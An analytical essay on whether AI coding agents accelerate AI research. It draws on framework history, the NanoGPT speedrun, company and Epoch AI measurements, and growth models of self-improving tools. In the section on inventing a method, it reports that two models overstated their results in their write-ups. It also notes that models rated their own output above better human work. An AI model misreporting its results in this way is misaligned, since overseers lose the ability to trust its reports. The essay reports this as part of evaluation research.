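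Actual progress may not have been smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. It describes long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. In such a record, a modest speed-up during the quiet years is easy to miss, and a big idea that happens to follow a new tool can be wrongly credited to the tool. The Transformer appeared in 2017, less than two years after TensorFlow. If frameworks brought it forward by six months, they made a substantial difference to the field that no trend line could reveal.

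### Tools, people and money arrived together

There is no clean period before the tools to use as a baseline. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) names Theano (2010), DistBelief (2012) and Caffe (2014) as the first generation of widely adopted frameworks. Theano therefore predates AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown's whole series falls within the period when researchers were adopting frameworks. Researchers did make one fast switch, from TensorFlow to PyTorch. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, The Gradient counted 82 PyTorch papers in 2018 and 280 in 2019, while TensorFlow papers rose only from 116 to 125. But these researchers were replacing one framework with another, and both had automatic differentiation.

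*Dive into Deep Learning* also gives a reason to doubt P2. It describes the 2010s as a "Cambrian explosion" of new techniques and counts free frameworks among the causes. On that view progress did jump, but around 2012, and people who deny it are mistakenly looking for the jump after 2015. So much else changed at the same time, however, that the effect of the frameworks is hard to isolate. Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018 in the computing used by the largest training runs, and a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion to $40 billion a year. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, faces the same problem with today's tools. It considers faster growth in AI capabilities useful evidence that AI is speeding up research, but hard to turn into a number because other things also contribute to that growth.

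Few people expected Google to give TensorFlow away, so Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, treated its release as a natural experiment. He used LinkedIn records of more than 180 million jobs to compare companies that already employed people with AI skills to those that did not. After the release, the market value of companies with assets that complement AI rose by about $11 million for each additional 1% of exposure to AI skills. But differences in AI skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain differences in the companies' productivity over the same period. Rock interprets this to mean that investors expected AI talent to become easier to find, which would make the companies' existing data and know-how more valuable later.

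Revenue at listed companies is very different from research progress, so this doesn't test P2 directly. It does show that a framework can have a real effect before any gain in output is measurable. Rock also found that people began adding AI skills to their profiles much faster after the release. If frameworks brought more people into the field, they caused some of the growth in researchers that makes their effect so hard to isolate. An analysis that subtracted all of that growth would understate what frameworks did.

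### The trend already contains the tools

A steady trend may mean that tools made little difference or that they helped keep it steady. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2017 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found in a broad range of cases that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Hernandez and Brown think it likely that rising investment was important in keeping AI's algorithms improving at the rate they measured. A tool that saves labour has the same effect as hiring. If ideas get harder to find while new tools keep arriving, one would expect a steady trend that would have slowed without the tools.

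Forecasts that extend the past trend in machine learning progress and then add the effect of AI coding assistance risk double counting, because the trend already includes the effects of frameworks, GPU libraries, notebooks and shared pretrained models. If AI coding assistance were just the next tool in that series and about as useful as the others, it would keep progress on the trend, and the right amount to add would be zero.

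How much to subtract depends on how big the earlier tools were. Suppose a tool of the framework's size had arrived every three years, each raising research input by 7.5%. Together, these tools would have added about 2.4% a year. Private investment in AI start-ups, a crude stand-in for the other inputs, grew by about 34% a year from 2012 to 2018. The tools would then account for only about 8% of the growth in research input, and the trend would have been only slightly less steep without them. The coding agent in the worked example raises research input by 39%, roughly as much as four or five frameworks at once. A forecaster who assumes one framework-sized tool every three years should therefore subtract one framework's worth from the agent's effect and keep the rest.

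### Seventy-seven records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Broad trends reflect many factors besides tools, but one public contest has logged each improvement and where it came from. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The main track's starting point is the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Every new record comes with the code changes and usually an explanation.

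In April 2026 a researcher at METR went through these changes with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and classified each one. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The researcher sorted the ideas by origin:

| Origin of the idea | Meaning | Contribution to the speedup |
|---|---|---|
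| Imported | taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted | existing work with significant changes | 3.0x |
| Invented | first devised in the speedrun | 1.6x |

The three factors multiply to about 31x, allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas supplied about 55% of the gain, adapted ideas 32% and invented ideas 14%. The researcher also graded the ideas by depth and found that shallow and moderate ones together accounted for about 21x of the 31x. Record 12, for example, consisted essentially of switching to FlexAttention, a then-new PyTorch feature for programming attention patterns efficiently, and brought a 30% speedup.

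The 6.7x includes more than the contribution of tools. The classification records whether an idea came from inside or outside the speedrun, so methods copied from published papers count as imported, as libraries do. Many of the early imports were research ideas, such as RoPE, a way of encoding each word's position in a sentence. FlexAttention is clearly a tool, and its 30% improvement accounts for roughly 8–10% of the speedrun's total gain on a logarithmic scale. Libraries also contain research, and PyTorch's developers did the sophisticated work in FlexAttention.

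Imports were also unusually plentiful because the contest started from an old design. Most of the first 20 records came from adding techniques that researchers elsewhere already knew, and only one, an optimiser called Muon, was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. A company working at the frontier has less to catch up on, so ready-made tools and ideas would probably account for a smaller share of its progress. Ideas also spread from the contest to large models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, whose developers later adopted Muon.

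Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents found a setting that the compiled code had been ignoring. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but they resembled recent human contributions and are too few for a comparison.

The speedrun's clock measures how long a model takes to train. Its records leave out the failed attempts, the hours people worked and the computing they used to find each improvement. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) illustrates how much they can omit. On a track that counts training steps instead of minutes, two coding agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks, and the record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement.

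Faster training helps research indirectly, since the same GPUs can test more ideas, but only if the gains carry over to the models researchers care about. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. After a later round of experiments, Prime Intellect said it was not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun scale up or would be used in real training.

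A training run can get faster because it needs fewer operations or because software executes the same operations more quickly, as many libraries do, and the speedup alone doesn't separate the two. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that almost all the gains in the contest came from needing fewer operations. Over a longer period, the share from faster execution looks much larger. METR cites an estimate by the economist Parker Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level on fixed hardware has become about 707 times faster since 2019, including the gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code. METR reports gains of 1.6x to 1.7x a year from reducing operations alone, which would give only 27x to 41x over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 20 came largely from the kind of software improvement that Hernandez and Brown left out of their count.

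## Whether AI coding tools reach beyond writing code

One objection to P3, the premise that AI coding assistance is the same kind of tool as frameworks, is that it could have greater breadth, meaning it could affect a larger share of research work. Automatic differentiation did one fixed job, whereas a coding agent could help with all six kinds of work.

However, researchers save time only on tasks that the tool does well enough for them to rely on the result. If touching a task were enough, AI coding assistance would already have a breadth of 100%, since any chatbot will give an opinion on which of four ideas to pursue. In 2026, agents touched nearly every kind of research work and did some of it reliably, but they were much less reliable at design and decision-making.

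### Automated design before language models

Some earlier tools also did more than one fixed job, so the contrast is less sharp than the objection suggests. In the sparse attention project, researchers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the number of other words that each word relates to. For years they chose such settings by hand or by grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. Choosing the values and running the experiments were both easy to automate, and researchers had programs for this before most of them had TensorFlow.

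James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) that picking combinations at random usually beats a grid. With nine training runs, a grid of three learning rates and three attention widths tests only three learning rates, while nine random combinations test nine. Usually only a few settings matter much, and random search tries more values of those. On networks with 32 settings, random search matched a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one.

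Random search is crude but hard to beat. Each random combination of settings has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of the possibilities, so the chance that at least one of 60 does is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, however many settings there are. Programs that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one did clearly beat random search, though, in a 2020 competition on tuning machine learning models. But if a person enters a poor range of possibilities, even the best 5% of them may be poor.

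Neural architecture search automated a more creative part of design, the structure of the network itself. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose others. They trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as the reward for teaching the first network to make better proposals. After 12,800 trial networks on 800 GPUs, the best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the best comparable network designed by people.

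Three years later, architecture search had a clearer success when Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le used it to find the basic version of EfficientNet, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. So a tool that automated design contributed to the results that people cite to show that tools changed little.

Much of the credit belongs to the people who set up the search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, with unpromising candidates stopped early, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture search method, on both of their benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found that the leading methods did about as well on average as picking architectures at random. If random picks do nearly as well, most of the options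 must already be good. For EfficientNet, the search arranged building blocks that people had invented for earlier networks.

Breadth alone does not make AI coding assistance new. Researchers used search tools in design, running and analysis, and no jump in progress followed. The tools replaced a researcher's guesses with a lot of computing, and a person first had to list the options and choose a score to maximise. An agent that could list the options and choose the score itself would be a different kind of tool.

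Many of the most impressive agent results don't yet show that AI coding tools reach beyond writing code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat skilled people at speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. In each case a program could score the result. Agents have more freedom than architecture search because they can rewrite any line of the code instead of choosing from preset options, but in these experiments they still depended on someone else for the score.

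### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' agents generated into Epoch AI's six kinds of work. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

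Changes in staff behavior support this. Posts in an internal channel where researchers asked for help with broken experiments fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams had fewer visitors at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped holding them. This is better evidence than opinion surveys, because researchers with a broken experiment have every reason to go wherever they get the best help. A framework could not have had this effect, and new frameworks probably caused many of the questions.

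The small share for planning is harder to interpret. OpenAI counted tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, and a decision takes far fewer of them than a program does. Three sentences from an agent that lead a researcher to drop a bad idea help the project more than their token count suggests. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so the mix may not match the work of those who come up with experiments.

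Agents are also taking on larger software-building tasks. For each change accepted into the public code of OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor's changes were estimated to need more than 24 hours of such work, which faster typing alone could not explain. The models may misjudge the hours, and a large change is not necessarily a valuable one.

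### How often the work succeeds

In a second report, published in November and covering tasks that researchers delegated in October, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help. The rate was 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. Success also varied by type of work between August and mid-October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users.

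The last pair of figures shows that agents were about three times as reliable at a job outside programming as at a difficult kind of programming, the opposite of what one would expect from a tool that only writes code. Jobs therefore don't get steadily harder for agents the further they are from coding.

A rough calculation shows what these rates mean for a researcher's time. Suppose a task takes $h$ hours by hand, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes $c$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. When the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. Then

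$$\text{task speedup} = \frac{h}{c + (1-p)h}$$

If describing and checking take a sixth of the original time, for example half an hour on a three-hour task, delegation saves time only when agents succeed more than one time in six. OpenAI's success rates then give:

| Delegated work | Finished without help | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 1.07x |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.42x |
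| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 0.96x |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 1.22x |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.65x |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | 1.09x |

On these assumptions, researchers who delegated the longer tasks in March would have lost a little time. A tool can apply to a task but have almost no value there, then become useful within months as its success rate rises.

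The calculation is too harsh because it treats every failure as a total loss. Udinmwen's article describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that researchers always notice when an agent's result is wrong.

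It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they stopped delegating tasks the model would probably fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they started delegating harder tasks, the rate would understate how much the models improved. Learning what to delegate helps researchers, so the time saved is real either way, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate the trend as a measure of AI capability.

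A survey in the November report gives a very different view of how far the tools reach. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), 101 people answered, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the labour speedup is 1.67x, close to the April guess of 1.6x in *My picture of the present in AI*. By Amdahl's law, a tool has to help with at least 40% of the work to achieve that. Building took up only 30% of the week in the earlier worked example, so either the respondents get substantial help with other work or OpenAI's staff spend much more of their time building. The survey question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the tool.

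### Inventing a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI reported an experiment in October that tested whether an agent can come up with something new, which none of these measurements do. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

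The design is clean because the models could not copy the answer, and the score is the size of the improvement instead of a pass or fail. But it compares the models with a human method that worked. Researchers try many methods that fail and publish few of them, so a typical skilled person with the same budget might also have fallen far short. One method is also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research, so its 2% may partly reflect that restriction. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

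### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended research, where no program can score the answer. They gave it the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent wrote a paper on each question, and they asked an author of the original paper to grade it like a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift, a change in the data that can make predictions unreliable, in models that work with tables.

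Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, extra money for GPUs and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The people who built the test had been too pessimistic about this part. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

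The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ones. But they then tested their ideas on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, took weak results as refutations and moved on to less ambitious ideas. The agent working on tables gave up six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that detectors of this kind could not work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five.

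The agents also received good advice and used it badly. Each had AI reviewers for its drafts, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviews mixed serious objections with many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

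In terms of the six kinds of work, the agents could build and run almost anything and produce plausible designs, but they failed at analysing results and deciding what to do next. They were also weak at communicating. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the graders found the writing dense and obscure.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original projects took months, and a new doctoral student with six days would probably have had a paper rejected too. More time might not have helped the agents, though, because they left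 much of their budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, to check that the agent software had not caused the earlier failure. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and started to scale up its best idea only when most of the money was gone. It did better in using a real dataset with a natural shift, but it still ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. OpenAI had credited the same model with post-training a smaller model called Luna, which means refining it after the main stage of training. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the prompt for that work as "fairly underspecified". The two results are compatible if post-training Luna meant applying known methods towards a known goal, even though the instructions were vague.

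### Tasks from an office

The models in those tests are no longer the strongest. In November, Epoch AI tested six more recent ones on tasks drawn from its own work, and published the results as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Staff graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models matched a contractor.

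Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a program can grade, so a forecaster who infers breadth from them will overestimate how much of a researcher's week an agent can take over. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The Opus 4.8 agents had similar faults, although they were weaker and a different team wrote and graded their tasks. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks cover only some of what an AI company's researchers do. Its requirement that work meet an employee's standard is also demanding, because work that falls short can still save the employee hours.

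### Is judgment catching up?

People who regard judgment as the remaining bottleneck can cite most of this evidence. Agents handle the work between choosing a good question and deciding what the answer means. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) invited scientists to rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent preprints, and 6,749 did so. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than those that don't, but no model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which people do more freely. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the finding may not carry over to AI research. The absence of null hypotheses also contrasts with the shadow evaluations, where agents were quick to conclude that nothing worked. Perhaps a model can fall back on a negative result without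 having the judgment to propose one worth testing.

Others think AI judgment is improving as coding did, only later. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, summarised by The Rundown AI, researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor, Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Anthropic reports a similar trend. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

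The companies' figures deserve some caution. Claude produced part of the ratings behind the 26%, and Epoch AI found in its November test that models preferred their own output to better work by people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, but people could still be firmly in charge if that is true. For example, a person who chooses to study sparse attention sets most of the direction, even if an agent then makes a hundred choices about how to implement it and the person's share of the decisions is only about 1%.

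OpenAI's success rates are the best evidence of a trend. In October, agents finished 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. But longer tasks are not necessarily vaguer, so agents may become able to do week-long jobs with clear goals while remaining poor at choosing the goals. No comparable series exists for judgment, because the tests of open-ended research are one-off and use different tasks and standards.

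Whether AI improves at research judgment as it did at coding probably depends on how easily that judgment can be scored. Models improved quickly at coding partly because a computer can run code against tests, so they can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result. Finding out whether a research decision was good may take months and a large training run. Kirgis and colleagues point to a possible shortcut, which is to train models on the verdicts of AI reviewers, if those reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' drafts, but both were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected everything. Evans found that automated judges agreed only weakly with experts, but also that a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the best existing models by up to 27%,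 closing the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. That suggests models can learn some research taste from human examples, but not that they could learn to judge ideas better than the people who rated them.

On present evidence, the bottleneck view describes 2026 better, because independent tests of several models found the same weaknesses and the counterexamples are mostly companies' accounts of their own work. It is much less certain that weak judgment keeps the gains small. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified scores. In the NanoGPT speedrun, most of the gain came from finding existing ideas and making them work, and an agent with mediocre judgment can do a lot of that. This may be why Cotra can conclude that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in pace even though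 its researchers still choose the questions.

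## Tools that improve with the models they help build

Besides breadth, the other main objection to P3 concerns how the tool changes over time. A researcher who learned PyTorch in 2019 would still recognise it today. But companies that make coding agents replace the underlying language model every few months, and their researchers use the current agent to help build the next model. A fixed tool produces only a level effect, so its speed-up fades. If AI coding tools keep getting better as models do, the speed-up might last or even grow.

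### What counts as feedback

A tool and a model improve each other only if the tool helps people build a better model and that model makes the tool better. Several older technologies come close to this.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. If someone adds an optimisation, the compiler makes other programs faster and, after compiling itself, also runs faster. Compiling it again brings no further speedup. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiles the compiler three times in a row and checks that the second and third copies match. A person still has to find the next optimisation.

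Engineers design chips with software that runs on chips, so each generation lets them simulate and lay out the next one faster. This feedback has operated for decades without making up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is why doubling chip density takes far more researchers than it used to. Feedback therefore defeats the argument from precedent only if it is strong enough.

Frameworks also improved after their release, mostly because more users reported bugs and contributed code. Features such as FlexAttention then sped up later research. But these gains depended on how many people worked on the framework, and the models trained with it did not help improve it until agents could write library code.

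For language models, there is strong evidence that better models make better tools. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. The models can still be compared because the task stayed the same, but the test doesn't measure how much Claude's work improved the next Claude.

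### The growth equation with an improving tool

In the growth model from earlier, $\dot{A}/A = A^{-b}R$, where $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $R$ is research input and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed tool multiplies $R$ once. Suppose instead that the tool multiplies researchers' labour by $A^t$, so that the labour speedup grows by a factor of $2^t$ whenever software efficiency doubles. (Here $t$ is an exponent, not a number of years.) If labour has exponent $a$ in research input, the tool multiplies research input by $A^{at}$, and

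$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{-b} \cdot A^{at} R = A^{at-b} R$$

where $R$ is now the research input that people and chips would supply without the tool.

Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, but it also gives researchers a better tool for finding it. If the number of people and chips stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{b-at}$ times as long as the one before it. Doublings take longer each time if the difficulty grows faster than the help from better tools, take the same time if both grow equally fast, and get shorter if the help grows faster.

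The next table sets $a$ to 0.5 and $b$ to 1, as in the earlier examples, and assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| $t$ | Labour speedup when efficiency doubles | First three doublings, in months | The loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays the same | 6, 12, 24 | none (fixed tool) |
| 0.4 | grows 1.3x | 6, 10.4, 18.2 | fades |
| 2 | grows 4x | 6, 6, 6 | holds steady |
| 3 | grows 8x | 6, 4.2, 3 | speeds up |

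The pattern in the last row can't continue for long, because it would produce infinitely many doublings in the first 21 months. Well before then, software would approach the limit of what is possible on a fixed number of chips.

A rough calculation suggests that today's tools belong in the second row. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 1.6x for the engineering speedup in April 2026, about fourteen months after Anthropic released a preview of its agent Claude Code. If the speedup was close to 1x at the preview and software efficiency tripled every year, $t$ is a little under 0.4. The speedup would have had to reach about 13x to hold the loop steady without more people or chips. The estimate of $t$ rests on two data points, one of which is a guess, and $t$ could have risen since as agents took on more kinds of work.

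Even a loop that would fade on its own can matter, because companies keep adding people and chips. If $R$ grows at a steady rate $g_R$, software efficiency eventually grows at $g_R/(b-at)$ instead of $g_R/b$. With $t$ at 0.4, that is 25% faster, so software efficiency would grow almost fourfold a year instead of threefold. If software accounts for half of overall progress, the total would grow about 12% faster. Unlike the boost from a framework, this growth effect lasts as long as the tool keeps improving at the same rate.

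The tool can keep improving at that rate only if it keeps becoming useful for new kinds of work. In the worked example of a forty-hour week, the agent's labour speedup was 1.94x. If later models made building and running experiments instant but were no more useful for analysis, decisions, design and communication, the speedup would rise to 2.46x and stop. $t$ would then fall to zero, leaving researchers with a larger level effect.

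### Models that speed up their own software

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for problems in which a program can score the answer. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, automated evaluators run and score each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. One of its targets was a kernel used in training Gemini itself. A kernel is a small program that does core arithmetic on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block size.

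AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It also reduced the time needed to tune a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. The technical paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), reports that the system sped up the training of the language model underlying it. AlphaEvolve in turn depends on how good that model is, and its results got worse when its developers replaced the mix of models with a single small one.

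The feedback loop was weak, however. By Amdahl's law, if a 23% faster kernel saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel took about 5% of that time, so even an instant kernel would have saved only about 5%. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain equals about three days of ordinary progress. The better rule keeps saving time for as long as Google trains models this way, but it doesn't help anyone find the next improvement. The developers called the gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

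A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool at Google for designing TPUs, the company's own AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, which is fast temporary storage, work that would previously have taken people months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks. But Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. There is good evidence that AlphaEvolve found a series of improvements in many places, but little evidence that each better Gemini made the next round of improvements larger.

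OpenAI's 2026 models offer a better candidate for a series. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run it for users. This and the model's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also speeds up its models with a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all in one pass. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, then launched and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The resulting draft model made text generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains don't overlap, the same budget now produces about 1.44 times as many tokens.

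The previous model, GPT-5.5, released in April, had done something similar. It analysed weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for spreading work across GPUs, which made it generate tokens more than 20% faster, according to the newsletter Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow*. So two models in a row improved the software that runs them, but that is a short series. The models also worked on different problems, so the larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol may only mean that its problems had more room for improvement.

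These gains make models cheaper to run, not to train, but they still allow more research for the same money because research now uses a lot of generated text. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay. Models also generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they learn from the results.

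OpenAI says its improvements compound, meaning that gains in routing, kernels and caching multiply one another. Any set of independent improvements does this, including those that people make. Feedback also requires one gain to make the next easier to find.

Some feedback only repairs damage the tool has caused. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the number of code changes Anthropic accepted each day rose about twelvefold between May and September, to over 30,000, until copies of its code outgrew their disk and memory limits. Claude helped build a replacement system, while seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. Without that work, the volume of AI-written code would have slowed everyone down, so part of Claude's contribution was to preserve an earlier gain.

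Zinner also describes a small experiment in which the tools around a model improved the model itself. When a model failed a training task, researchers let it try again with different prompts, tools and rules, then trained it on the successful attempts. Without the extra help, the trained model completed 62% of tasks in a benchmark covering several apps, compared with 53% after standard training and 40% before any training. The model had only nine billion parameters, and whether frontier models benefit as much is an open question.

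### Can the loop overcome diminishing returns?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known quantitative case that the loop could speed up, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research, with hardware held constant, so their argument concerns a much more capable tool than a 2026 coding agent.

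Full automation would first bring a large increase in labour. A company with enough chips to train a frontier model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. At that rate, the 1.44x gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's work equals about three months of progress. They guess that the extra labour would shorten the doubling time to a month or two, but acknowledge that the copies might think slowly at first. If matching one second of an expert's thought took a model thousands of seconds, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

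What happens next depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the growth equation, $r$ is $1/b$. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, a model that is twice as efficient to run can supply twice as many researchers, so $t$ is 1. If labour were the only input, the loop would speed up when $r$ was above 1 and fade when it was below 1.

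Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days:

- With $r$ at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months and slows down after that.
- With $r$ at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Even if the loop fades, the year still brings extraordinary progress, because most of the gain comes from the sudden increase in labour. Someone could therefore reject the idea of a runaway loop and still expect full automation to cause a very large jump.

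To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, $r$ was probably about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out new capabilities, as well as techniques such as better prompting and faster text generation, whose gains multiply those from better training algorithms.

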